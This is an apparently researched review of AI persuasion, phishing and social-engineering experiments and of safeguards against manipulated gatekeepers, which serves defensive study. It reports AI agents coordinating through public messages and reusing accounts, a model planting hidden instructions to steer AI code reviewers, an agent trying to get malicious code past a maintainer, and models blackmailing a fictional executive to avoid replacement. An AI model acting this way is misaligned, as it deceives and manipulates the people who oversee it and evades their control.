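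In AISI's test, one agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others working on the same challenge, along with instructions for reusing its accounts and materials. Later agents found and used them, which is one way to save effort. A maintainer who blocks one agent may therefore face another that starts with the first one's accounts and materials.

These two cases cannot show how often such attempts succeed, because failed and undiscovered attempts are missing, as they are from the record of company breaches. The AISI agent left a complete record only because it was running in a test. The cases also do not show which tactic mattered most. The XZ case combined patience, real help and pressure, and the 2026 maintainer had a public warning as well as the agent's reassurances.

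Both targets were also public projects, where anyone can open an account and nobody has to prove who they are. Inside a company, an outsider would have to steal an employee's login or get hired to pose as a supportive colleague. But a company that lets AI agents review each other's code could recreate the problem. Three approvals from copies of the same model are worth little more than one if the copies share a blind spot or respond to the same hidden instruction. Mythos 5 seems to have anticipated such reviewers. Anthropic examined eight of the model's other runs and found that in five it had tried to plant instructions to steer an AI code reviewer.

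## Experiments on how well AI systems persuade and deceive people

The AI agent that tried to get malicious code past a software maintainer in July 2026 failed, but we can't estimate from one failure how often such attempts would succeed. Researchers have tested AI persuasion on more than 100,000 volunteers. Most of these experiments measure political opinions, which are easy to record and can be changed without hurting anyone. A few are closer to social engineering and test whether AI can get people to click a link, give information over the telephone or install an app.

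### Debates and quizzes against human opponents

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each participant debated another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 in writing for about ten minutes, and rated their agreement with the proposition before and after. Some opponents received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

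GPT-4 with this information was more persuasive than human opponents without it 64.4% of the time, excluding ties. GPT-4 without the information did not clearly outperform people, and having it did not measurably help human opponents. The researchers originally concluded that personal data had made GPT-4 more persuasive. They withdrew that conclusion in September 2026 in an *Author Correction* (2026), because the p-value for the difference between GPT-4 with and without the data was 7%, not 4% as first published. The experiment may have been too small to detect a real difference.

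*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used a ten-question quiz. Its questions had correct answers, which made it a better test of deception than opinion questions such as those about school uniforms. Quiz takers chatted with a persuader, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and earned money for correct answers. For each question, the persuader had to promote either the right answer or the wrong one, and the human persuaders earned money when they succeeded.

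Quiz takers chose the wrong answer 46% of the time when Claude promoted it and 35% of the time when a person did. People who took the quiz alone got about 30% of the questions wrong, so much of this was ordinary error. Claude's deception lowered accuracy from 70% to 55%, about twice the drop that human persuaders caused. A second model, DeepSeek v3, also beat the human persuaders at promoting wrong answers, but it did not beat them overall.

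Claude's advantage over human persuaders was about 13 percentage points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question. The decline came from the questions on which Claude promoted the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had confidently rejected one of these answers followed Claude less often afterwards, while rejecting a human persuader's wrong answer had no such effect. This is encouraging for people who work with the same AI system every day, but Claude was trying to mislead the quiz takers about half the time. An agent that deceives its overseer once in 1,000 actions would give the overseer far fewer chances to learn.

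*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined earlier studies and found almost no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. The results depended heavily on the model, the topic and whether people could reply, although there were few studies. Larger experiments have tested some of these conditions separately.

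### Why more information persuades more people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest of these experiments. The researchers had 76,977 UK adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement on a 100-point scale, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

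Giving the model personal information about the participant added less than one point to its effect. Using ten times as much computing power to train a model added about 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model responds, were 3.5 points apart. Models moved opinions by 10.6 points when told to supply facts and evidence, compared with 8.3 points when told simply to be persuasive. An attacker may therefore gain more from changing a model's instructions than from collecting facts about the target, at least when the aim is to win an argument.

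Conversations with a model were also 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message it wrote. A gatekeeper who asks an agent to explain itself could therefore become easier to persuade, unless they check the answers against another source.

The most persuasive settings tended to produce more false claims. When the researchers told GPT-4o to supply information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. The false claims do not seem to have made the models more persuasive, though. When the researchers told another model to make things up, it made more false claims but persuaded no more people.

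Newer models may not have to give up any accuracy to persuade people. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), a chatbot made almost three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% of them passed the accuracy threshold. A reviewer could check every statement in such a message, find nearly all of them true, and still be misled by what it left out. People in the same study were less persuaded when they knew the chatbot intended to persuade them. Disclosure helps when a product's developer is honest, but an attacker has no reason to disclose that intention.

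### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Most earlier studies compared AI with ordinary people with little practice at persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used much stronger opponents, including four world champion debaters and canvassers who had held a median of about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers could win up to £1,000. The debaters chose the policy issues that everyone argued about. Participants did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

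| Human persuaders | Preparation | AI's lead in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 online workers | None | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours, including practice against the AI | 4.1 |
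| The 43 coached debaters, against an AI limited to human speed and length | The same | 0.0 |

The last row suggests that the AI's advantage came from the length and speed of its messages. The debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from 37 to 12 and its lead disappeared.

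Across the experiments, groups that made more claims persuaded more people. Each claim may add a little weight, or a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations, but they do show that people were bad at noticing falsehoods. Whether people felt that a persuader had lied was almost unrelated to the share of the persuader's claims that were false.

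Among participants the researchers contacted again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and that of human persuaders from 7.3 to 0.4. This fading matters in an election, where people vote long after a conversation, but it would not protect a help desk, because an attendant who resets a login does the damage immediately.

### From opinions to actions

Changing a gatekeeper's opinion helps an attacker only if it leads the gatekeeper to act. A further experiment in Hackenburg and colleagues' 2026 study of expert persuaders tested whether the AI could get people to donate money. It compared the AI with canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. After talking with the AI or a canvasser, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the canvassers raised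 it by 7 pence, compared with donations from people who had chatted about something unrelated.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) also found a large effect on behaviour, with conversations with AI making participants 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition. But the AI's effect on attitudes had no detectable correlation with its effect on behaviour. A model that is unusually good at changing political opinions may therefore be no better than others at persuading someone to reset a password. Companies that want to know how well a model can do this need to test directly whether people comply with its requests.

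### Phishing emails written by AI

*Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2024) reports a small experiment in which AI-written phishing emails had a 54% click rate, the same as emails written by human experts. A single generic spam email had a 12% click rate. These figures match a widely repeated statistic that AI raises the click rate on phishing emails from 12% to 54%. *SoK* (2025), a survey of AI-written phishing, cites 12% for "traditional campaigns" and 54% for AI-enabled operations.

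Heiding and colleagues randomly divided 101 people, mostly from universities, into four groups. One group received a spam email, and another received an email that experts had written for students and researchers in general. The other two groups received individual emails that an AI system had written after searching the internet for information about each person. In one of these two groups, a person could step in to improve the result, and the click rate was 56%.

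| Email | Tailoring | Click rate |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted spam | Slight | 12% |
| Written by experts | One email for the whole group | 54% |
| Written by AI | A separate email for each person | 54% |
| Written by AI with human help | A separate email for each person | 56% |

The experiment supports the claim that tailored emails work better than generic spam, but it is weak evidence that AI matches human experts. With about 25 people in each group, the true click rates for the AI's and the experts' emails could differ by more than 20 percentage points in either direction. The experts wrote only one email for everyone, and they might have done better with the individual information the AI had. The participants had also signed up to receive targeted marketing emails as part of the study, so they had more reason to click than an employee who wasn't expecting any.

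A year earlier, AI had done worse than people. In *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), 30% to 44% of recipients clicked on emails written by GPT-4, compared with 69% to 79% for emails that people wrote using rules for making a message credible and relevant. The two experiments suggest that AI improved rapidly, although the emails and participants differed.

The cost of phishing may matter more than the click rate. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation could make phishing up to 50 times more profitable when attackers have many targets. Their system found accurate and useful information about 88% of participants without human help. If an attacker can cheaply write a different email to each of 100 employees, colleagues can no longer use one employee's report to recognize the other 99 emails.

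Personal details seem to matter more in phishing than in political argument. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), people rated emails that AI had written using public social media posts. The less personal emails seemed more suspicious. Seven of the ten most suspicious had weak personalisation, compared with two of the ten least suspicious. This makes sense because a detail about someone's project is evidence that the sender knows them, but does nothing to strengthen an argument about taxes.

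Wrong details can also give an attacker away. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) tests this by giving a model four increasing amounts of workplace information and asking people how convincing the resulting emails are. Participants knew the emails were simulated phishing and only said what they would do, so their ratings are useful for comparing emails but don't measure how often people would actually click.

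### Telephone calls by AI

AI callers can answer questions, unlike the recording that tricked some employees at Arizona State University. In *On the Feasibility of Fully AI-automated Vishing Attacks*, Figueiredo and Carvalho (2024) built an AI caller from publicly available technology by combining a language model with speech-to-text and text-to-speech software. In an experiment with 240 participants, the caller persuaded many to reveal sensitive information, including some who had been explicitly warned about voice phishing. Similarly, in the Twente telephone experiment, people who remembered a warning still ran the caller's program.

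There is little evidence about whether people would recognise an AI voice during such a call. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) notes that few studies have placed synthetic voices in realistic scam scripts. It also cites research in which a caller's accent affected how susceptible people were, so results from one country or kind of caller may not apply to another.

An AI caller may also lack the advantage that AI has in writing, because an AI and a person can speak at about the same speed. If the AI's lead over debaters came from the volume of information, it might be no more persuasive than a skilled human caller. But it could still call many help desks at once, so even a modest success rate would be enough.

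### A week of friendly messages

Real social engineers may spend weeks gaining someone's trust before they ask for anything. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, studied this approach in romance-baiting scams, in which criminals befriend people online and then persuade them to put money into fake investments. They interviewed 145 insiders from the organisations that run these scams. All 34 interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT daily, for tasks such as translating messages and drafting replies.

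The researchers then recruited volunteers for what they described as a study of how people form relationships online. Each volunteer exchanged text messages with two partners for seven days. One was a university employee trained for six hours in the scammers' methods, and the other was an AI agent posing as a person. On the last day, each partner tried to persuade the volunteer to install a harmless app.

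Of the 22 people who finished, 46% agreed to the AI's request and 18% to the human's. They reported more trust in the AI and sent it most of their messages, and some described it as a good listener. The difference in compliance is only six people, and the two partners recommended different apps, so the AI's app may simply have been more appealing. The employees also had much less experience than real scammers. Still, the study is valuable because it is one of the few to measure compliance with a request after repeated contact. Unlike Claude during the quiz, the AI did not seem to lose its advantage over the week. It spent that time being pleasant, so the volunteers had little reason to grow suspicious.

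The researchers also ran the conversations through three commercial safety filters, which flagged none of them. Sympathetic conversation looks harmless until the request comes, much like the useful work before the XZ Utils attack.

### Whether AI manipulates without being told to

Researchers at Google DeepMind separately measured how often an AI system tries to manipulate people and how well it succeeds, in studies of 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*). Participants discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal, such as getting them to support the policy. In one condition, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In another, they gave it the goal but told it not to deceive anyone or invent information. A control group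 read one-sided information cards instead.

Another AI model checked the replies in the policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to guilt or fear, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the persuading model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when that model had only the goal. Some of these replies may have been honest persuasion, because a warning about a real danger also appeals to fear. Still, the result suggests that a goal alone can lead a model to put some pressure on people.

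More manipulation did not reliably produce more success. On public policy, both versions of the model changed more beliefs than the cards did, with no clear difference between them. On investments, the instructions to manipulate helped with one of four measures. On health supplements, the version with only a goal was less effective than the cards at strengthening people's existing preferences. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures. Counting manipulative phrases is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether people give in. A test on one subject or in one country may also not predict the result in another.

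In 2025 Anthropic published simulated tests in which a model, acting as an email assistant at an invented company, learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Models from several developers often threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. Critics called the scenario contrived because it gave the model a motive, a secret and few other ways to protect itself. Anthropic acknowledged these limits and said it knew of no such case in real use. The tests also could not measure whether blackmail would work, because the executive was fictional.

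The objection applies less to the July 2026 incident, in which the model found its own targets and invented its own identities. Developers now treat the possibility more seriously in their documents. *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* (Levy, Yang and Pelrine, 2026) reports that Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 mentions social engineering as a possible contributor to several of its main risks, and that OpenAI has reported a similar inclination to deceive in GPT-6 Astra, based on AISI's simulated test. This evidence still comes mostly from tests, which cannot show how often models manipulate the people they work with every day.

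### Which developers track manipulation

Large AI developers publish frameworks that list the dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model acquires them. In September 2025, Google DeepMind (2025) added a "critical capability level" for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*. The level covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically. Google DeepMind still described it as exploratory in March 2026. It remains in version 3.1 of the framework, which dates from 17 April 2026 according to an outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

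The framework places manipulation in its section on misuse, which covers people who use a model to cause harm. A model that manipulated its own overseers would fit better in the section on misalignment. The levels in that section concern stealth, a model's awareness of its own situation, and AI research. Stealth could include deceiving an overseer, but it is not the same as persuading one to agree.

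OpenAI, by contrast, dropped persuasion from the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which reduced the list of tracked risks to three categories. The first version had graded persuasion, cybersecurity, weapons and model autonomy from low to critical. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company would handle persuasion through its rules for how models should behave, restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a broader social and regulatory issue instead of a core risk.

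That would be a reasonable way to deal with political propaganda, which no single company can control, but it suits the manipulation of gatekeepers less well. An AI company can test whether its model can talk a reviewer into approving bad code, and withhold it from release if it succeeds too often. Rules for the model's behaviour also give little protection when the model doesn't follow them.

### What carries over to trained gatekeepers

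A code reviewer should be harder to persuade than a typical participant in these experiments. Most participants had no rule to follow and nothing to lose by changing their minds. The quiz takers could lose money, but the rules kept them from looking up the answers. A reviewer can test the code or ask a colleague, and the lie-detection research suggests that such checks work far better than careful listening.

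Expertise may protect people less than we would expect. In the experiments with expert persuaders, the AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew a lot about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew little. But even the knowledgeable participants were members of the public. Someone who knows exactly what a normal login request looks like might resist much better, as the nurses who knew the drug did in the second hospital study.

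Other differences make the gatekeeper's position worse. People who approve an agent's actions often read long explanations that the agent can produce almost instantly, and AI had its greatest advantage under these conditions. Participants in the political studies chose to spend about ten minutes in a conversation, whereas a busy reviewer may have less time to question each claim.

Months of working with an agent could make an overseer more or less wary of it. The overseer might learn the agent's weaknesses, as the quiz takers learned to doubt Claude, or come to rely on it, as the volunteers did during the week of friendly messages. The quiz lasted ten questions and the messages seven days, so neither study shows which effect would be stronger after a year of mostly honest work. Experts also disagree about how effective AI persuasion would be. When Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers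 to rank five ways in which AI might persuade staff to weaken human control, nearly every scenario received every rank from riskiest to least risky, largely because of this disagreement.

To measure the risk directly, a company could have an AI agent work with its reviewers for several months and occasionally ask them to approve something the rules forbid. Another group of reviewers would receive the same requests from a human colleague. The company would also have to count how often each group refused legitimate requests.

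## Evidence on safeguards that do not rest on one person's judgement

Training seldom makes employees much better at spotting manipulation, and AI systems are becoming more persuasive, so some safeguards are designed to stop an attack even after it has fooled somebody. A security key works only on the site it was registered with, so the employee doesn't have to judge whether a login page is genuine. Other safeguards add a second person or source of information, or limit the damage that one mistaken approval can do.

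### How a security key stops a fake login page

A security key is a small device, usually plugged into a computer, that replaces the code an employee would otherwise type when logging in. In *Security Keys*, Lang, Czeskis and colleagues describe the design Google gave its own staff. They assumed that most users would type their password into a well-made fake login page.

When an employee registers the key with a website, the key creates two linked numbers for that site alone and ties them to the web address the browser gives it. The site stores the public number, and only the key can use the private one.

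At each login, the site sends a random number called a challenge. The browser passes the challenge to the key, together with the address of the page that is actually open. If that address is the registered one, the key waits for the employee to touch it, then signs the challenge with the private number. The site checks the signature with the public number and lets the employee in.

An attacker might copy the login page and put it at a slightly different address. The copy can collect the employee's password and pass on a challenge from the real site. But the browser gives the key the copy's address, which doesn't match the registered one, so the key doesn't sign. Even if the employee believes the page is real, the attacker gets no signature. A six-digit code lacks this protection because the employee can see it, and can type it into the wrong page or read it out to a caller.

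NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define phishing resistance as protection that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant", meaning the person logging in. Codes that people type in, whether from a text message or an app, do not qualify because a fake login page can relay them to the real one.

Passkeys, which *State of Passkey Authentication in the Wild* (2026) dates to 2022, use the same method but can be stored on an ordinary phone or laptop. Some also synchronise between devices through a cloud account, which makes losing a phone less of a problem but gives attackers another account to target. NIST does not accept synchronised passkeys at its highest level of login security.

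### What happened when companies issued keys

Google has reported the best-known results. Engadget's *Mandatory keys cut successful phishing attacks on Google to zero* (2018) says that the company began requiring more than 85,000 employees to use security keys in 2017 and had had no account takeovers from phishing since. Google's statement to Krebs on Security covered only "reported or confirmed" takeovers, which would exclude any the company failed to notice. Google also had other defences and no comparison group. Still, Google is an attractive target, and a year or more without a known takeover among 85,000 people is a much better result than that of any large training trial.

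In July 2022, an attacker texted at least 76 employees of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, within one minute. The messages linked to a copy of the company's login page, and three employees entered their passwords. According to Cloudflare's *The mechanics of a sophisticated phishing scam and how we stopped it* (2022), the attacker then tried the passwords on the real page but could not get past the security key requirement. A very similar attack at around the same time succeeded against another company, Twilio.

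Cloudflare sells some of the products it credits, and the two companies probably differed in more than their login methods. But after employees had been tricked into giving up their passwords, Cloudflare recorded login attempts with the correct password and no valid key, which is what we would expect if the key had stopped the attacker.

A key offers little protection against an intruder who controls a computer on which the employee has already logged in. The fake Cloudflare page was also set up to download a program for controlling the victim's computer remotely, though nobody at Cloudflare got that far. Lang and colleagues also point out that the key has no screen, so a clever attacker could change the details of a transaction before the user touches the key to confirm it. If a company used keys to confirm an AI agent's actions, a touch would prove that someone was present, but not that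 they knew what they were approving.

A site also has to require the security key, because if its login page accepts a text-message code instead, an attacker can steer the employee towards that option.

### When an employee loses the key

The help desk is the main remaining weak point, because employees lose keys and someone has to restore their access. If an attendant will register a new key for anyone who knows an employee number, an attacker can bypass the key's cryptography by phoning the attendant.

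NIST's guidelines, written for US government services, set stricter conditions for recovering an account protected by two login factors. The user can supply two recovery codes obtained by different methods, supply one code and a login factor they still have, or repeat the original identity check. Other routes, such as speaking to an agent, require a documented risk analysis. The service must also notify the user of every recovery. The guidelines forbid identifying people by voice, which is sensible because software can now imitate voices.

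Other national agencies have focused on the same weak point. After the attacks on British retailers, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to review how help desks identify staff before resetting passwords, especially staff with powerful accounts (Ellison and Whitehouse, *Incidents impacting retailers*). Australia's cyber agency, ASD's ACSC (2025), warned that the group Scattered Spider targets large companies and the contractors who run their help desks. It was announcing a joint advisory from the FBI (2025) and agencies in several countries, which recommends phishing-resistant logins. This advice draws on investigations of real attacks, but agencies have not tested how much each measure helps.

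### Checking through a second channel

A help desk can protect resets with a second-channel check, in which the attendant ends the call and phones the employee on a number already in the staff records. An impostor who has learned the answers to every security question, as the Co-op's attacker had, still fails unless they also control the employee's phone. If the employee answers, they can say that they didn't ask for a reset.

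The best measurements of this kind of check come from consumer accounts. In *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover*, Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues (2019) analysed more than 350,000 attempts to break into Google accounts. When a login looked suspicious, Google asked for further proof of identity, and the researchers recorded whether the attacker got through.

| Further proof of identity | Phishing-based attempts stopped | Targeted attempts stopped |
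|---|---|---|
| Approving a prompt on a registered phone | 99% | 90% |
| Entering a code sent by text message | 96% | 76% |
| Recalling information, such as a backup email address | As few as 10% | No figure |

Google gave each account the strongest check it allowed rather than assigning checks at random, so people who had to recall information were usually those who had not registered a phone. They may have been easier targets in other ways, but that is unlikely to explain a difference between 10% and 99%. Attackers who have already phished someone often know the kind of facts needed to pass the weakest check, and many help desks ask for similar facts.

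The figures for targeted attacks are less certain because they come from only 453 challenges on 214 accounts. They also cover attackers trying to log in, not callers who could argue with an attendant or invent a reason to skip the check.

An approval prompt on an employee's phone works well when an attacker is deceiving the help desk, because the real employee has no reason to approve it, but works badly when the employee is the one being deceived, as at ReliaQuest. Some attackers send prompts repeatedly until the target accepts one, which ASD's ACSC calls push bombing. NIST recommends limiting how many prompts a service can send.

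The contact route must also be one the attacker can't control. In a SIM swap, for example, an attacker gets a phone company to move someone's number to a new SIM card and then receives that person's calls. If an attendant changes an employee's registered number at an impostor's request, as allegedly happened at Clorox, a call-back will reach the impostor instead of the employee. NIST treats changing a registered number like adding a new login method, so the change needs its own checks.

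Second-channel checks also stop some legitimate users. Doerfler and colleagues studied 1.2 million challenges to legitimate users, and 52% failed to sign in at the challenge. More than 97% got into their accounts within a short time, so most of the failures only caused a delay. An employee travelling without a phone could have more trouble.

### Two people instead of one

A two-person rule requires two authorised people for a sensitive action. American rules for handling nuclear weapons require at least two authorised people to be present, each able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In banks, one employee commonly enters a large payment and another releases it. Software projects can set their systems to block a change until someone other than its author approves it. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could add code to XZ Utils without anyone else's approval.

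The absence of unauthorised nuclear launches is weak evidence that the two-person rule works, because the weapons have many other protections. A simple calculation gives a better idea of what a second person can add.

Let q be the chance that one reviewer misses a malicious change, and suppose a second reviewer is equally skilled. Let ρ, the Greek letter rho, be the correlation between their misses. It is 0 if they miss attacks independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The chance that both miss the change is

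q² + ρq(1 − q)

The chance that two reviewers both miss a malicious change is the chance if their mistakes were independent, plus the extra risk from shared mistakes. If each reviewer misses 20% of malicious changes, two independent reviewers will both miss 4%. If the correlation between their mistakes (ρ) is 0.5, they will both miss 12%. The second reviewer will then miss 60% of the changes the first missed, instead of 20%.

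To get the combined miss rate back to 4% with ρ still at 0.5, each reviewer would have to cut their own miss rate from 20% to about 7%. Making the reviewers more independent is probably easier.

Several things make two code reviewers' mistakes correlate. Both may read the author's misleading explanation before the code. A junior reviewer may assume that a senior one has already found any problems, while the senior one relies on the junior to be thorough. Both may be rushing to meet the same deadline. An attacker can also raise the correlation by telling both reviewers the same convincing story.

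### What happens when hospitals require two checks

Hospitals have studied second checks more closely than most organisations, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) is based on direct observation of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, which the researchers call a primed check.

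Primed checks brought no clear benefit. The estimated odds of an error were 11% lower with a double check, but the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 21% higher. The study included too few independent checks to show much about them. When nurses chose to do a double check that the rules did not require, the odds of an error were 29% lower, but these nurses may have been more careful anyway or had more time.

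Other research is also inconclusive. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review of 13 studies, identified three of good quality. One linked double checks to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only how often nurses followed the double-checking rule.

*Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an observational study of children's wards, described primed checks as "performative at best". Nurses needed two signatures but often lacked the time or staff for two real checks. One nurse saw no reason to repeat the process for a dose that had not changed in three shifts, because "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, a simulation for hospital staff, participants completed a median of one of the seven items in a double check.

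*Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies and found that interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a second nurse made proper checks less likely. Earlier work it cites suggests that junior nurses may hesitate to question a senior colleague, and that each checker may leave responsibility to the other. The review recommends saving independent checks for higher-risk situations and giving staff time to do them. Reminders, training with feedback and barcode systems that record each check improved compliance in some studies, but few researchers have tested them well.

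Nurses mostly look for honest mistakes, so these results may not apply directly to attacks. But the causes of poor checking seem likely to affect code reviewers too. A company could make its reviewers' judgements more independent by hiding the first reviewer's verdict until the second has decided, and by having the second confirm the purpose of the change with someone other than its author.

### Permission to refuse

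A second person adds little if they notice a problem but don't feel able to object. Airlines developed crew resource management, a form of training in communication and teamwork, partly because junior crew members in some crashes saw the danger but did not challenge the captain forcefully enough. The training teaches captains to invite objections and crews to state them plainly. It is hard to tell from accident rates how much this has helped, because crashes are rare and aircraft, procedures and training have all changed over the same decades.

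*A systematic review exploring the content and outcomes of interventions* describes two studies of similar training, in which anaesthesiologists attended a workshop on speaking up and went through simulated scenarios that gave them reasons to challenge a surgeon, a nurse or another anaesthesiologist. Pian-Smith and colleagues found that participants spoke up better, while Raemer and colleagues found no statistically significant change.

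Even in the first study, scores improved much less than the researchers had expected, although they had told participants that there would be opportunities to practise speaking up. In both studies, participants were less likely to challenge the circulating nurse, who assists around the operating room. Fear of rank probably does not explain this, since the nurse is not the anaesthesiologist's superior. The review suggests that participants did not appreciate the nurse's role.

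Training people to speak up in a simulation may not change how they treat a real superior, who can affect their career. Participants also know that nobody will get hurt, and an actor playing a superior may be easier to challenge than a real one. In *A behavioural study of obedience in health professional students*, the actors who played doctors tended to be dismissive rather than authoritative, and staff running the sessions wondered whether this had made it easier for students to object.

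Other simulations suggest why people hold back. In *Facing hierarchy*, eight trainee obstetricians watched their supervising physician make a dangerous decision. Some responses only repeated clinical information the supervisor already had, while others arranged the facts to change the supervisor's mind. In *The patient is awake and we need to stay calm*, junior staff were reluctant to challenge a leader openly, mainly, they said, because the patient could hear. A code reviewer might similarly keep quiet about a suspicious request during a call with a customer.

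*Maybe I'm not that approachable* argues that researchers have focused too much on making junior staff braver and too little on what leaders do to keep them silent. In its simulations, an obstetrician secretly working with the study team made five scripted errors or breaches of professional conduct in front of colleagues. Training leaders as well makes sense because a subordinate who learns to object will soon stop if the boss reacts badly.

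Companies can also make refusal less personal. An attendant can explain that the system requires a call-back before a login is reset, without accusing the caller of lying. A second reviewer who refuses can make it easier for the first to refuse, as the refusing teachers did for participants in Milgram's experiment. These are reasonable inferences, but the medical studies did not test them.

### Limits on what one approval can unlock

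A company can also accept that someone will eventually approve a bad request and limit the consequences, as ReliaQuest says its device check did.

Suppose a help desk can reset 10,000 accounts, of which 50 belong to administrators who control important systems. If administrators must prove their identity in person to a separate team before a reset, a caller who fools a help-desk attendant can no longer reach those systems directly, and nothing changes for the other 99.5% of employees. A report described by SecurityBrief UK recommends limiting help-desk privileges and requiring in-person verification or a manager's approval before anyone resets or transfers a second login factor. The help desk also needs to confirm a manager's approval through a second channel, since an attacker can pose as a manager.

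Limits reduce what an attacker gains by deceiving someone, though they don't make deception less likely. They also contain the damage when someone approves a request by accident. But an intruder can still use an ordinary account to prepare a better attack.

### Delays on urgent requests

A delay gives someone else time to notice a mistake. NIST says that account recovery may involve extended waiting times, and its requirement to notify users lets them object during the wait. Suppose 60% of employees read such a notice within an hour and 95% within a day. If a reset takes effect at once and the intruder starts using the account an hour later, as at the Co-op, 40% of employees will not yet know about it. If the reset takes effect only after a day, 5% will not know by then. This assumes that the attacker cannot read or delete the notice.

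Delays also weaken the time pressure that attackers often use, because an attendant who cannot speed up a reset has no reason to hurry. But honest employees also have urgent problems, and attackers can exploit any exception for emergencies, as they did with police data requests.

Organisations can make access faster to remove than to grant. NIST advises that failing to cancel a compromised login method usually does more harm than cancelling a good one by mistake. By the same reasoning, staff could stop an AI agent immediately but would have to wait and get a second approval before giving it more permissions. This arrangement would be less suitable where stopping the system is itself dangerous, as it might be in a hospital.

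### Reporting without blame

These safeguards work better if employees report mistakes quickly. At Cloudflare, employees began reporting the text messages about a minute after the attacker sent the first ones. Two minutes later, the company had blocked the fake site on its own devices, and it warned all staff within ten minutes of the start. The hosting provider took the site down after 37 minutes. More than 90% of the reports that Cloudflare's security team receives turn out to be harmless, but the company says it never discourages over-reporting. It did not reprimand the three employees who entered their passwords.

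The lack of blame plausibly caused the fast response, but one company's account cannot show that it did. This explanation may conflict with the Swiss phishing trial, in which copying a warning to an employee's manager reduced later clicks. A threat could make people more careful but also less willing to admit a mistake, and a company that judges its programme only by clicks would miss the second effect.

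### Do safeguards drive people to work around them?

One objection to these safeguards is that people avoid those that slow them down, and the hospital studies support it. Each double check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, and nurses carried out between 52% and 97% of the double checks in the studies reviewed. NIST similarly warns that repeated logins encourage workarounds, and recommends letting a login last for a limited session instead.

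Workarounds can unintentionally remove a safeguard. Lassak, Lindemann and Kowalewski (2025), in *From TOTPs to Security Keys*, studied 34 employees of a German IT company who normally logged in with a password and a temporary code, usually from a phone. Some employees at the company had set up their password manager to fill in the code automatically. This saved time, but anyone who got into the password manager could obtain both the password and the code.

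The objection is much weaker for security keys because they can save time. Lang and colleagues found that Google employees logged in faster with keys than with typed codes. During the period they examined, 3% of logins with codes failed, compared with none of those with keys. Google's support staff estimated that the switch saved thousands of hours a year. The company had to buy about two keys per employee, but judged the savings worth the cost.

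Results at smaller companies are more mixed. Lassak and colleagues found that keys with a fingerprint reader cut login times by nearly five seconds, while keys that needed a PIN were not significantly faster. Employees were more satisfied with both kinds of key than with codes, but they had volunteered for the study and may have been more open to keys than their colleagues. Lassak and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which many of the eight employees gave up their keys because a password manager was much faster.

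Many complaints in the German study were about inconsistent login procedures, which keys alone did not fix. Some services did not support keys, so employees still needed passwords and codes to use those services. A company in this position keeps some of the old inconvenience, and those services remain open to phishing.

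## What is known about the staff who oversee AI

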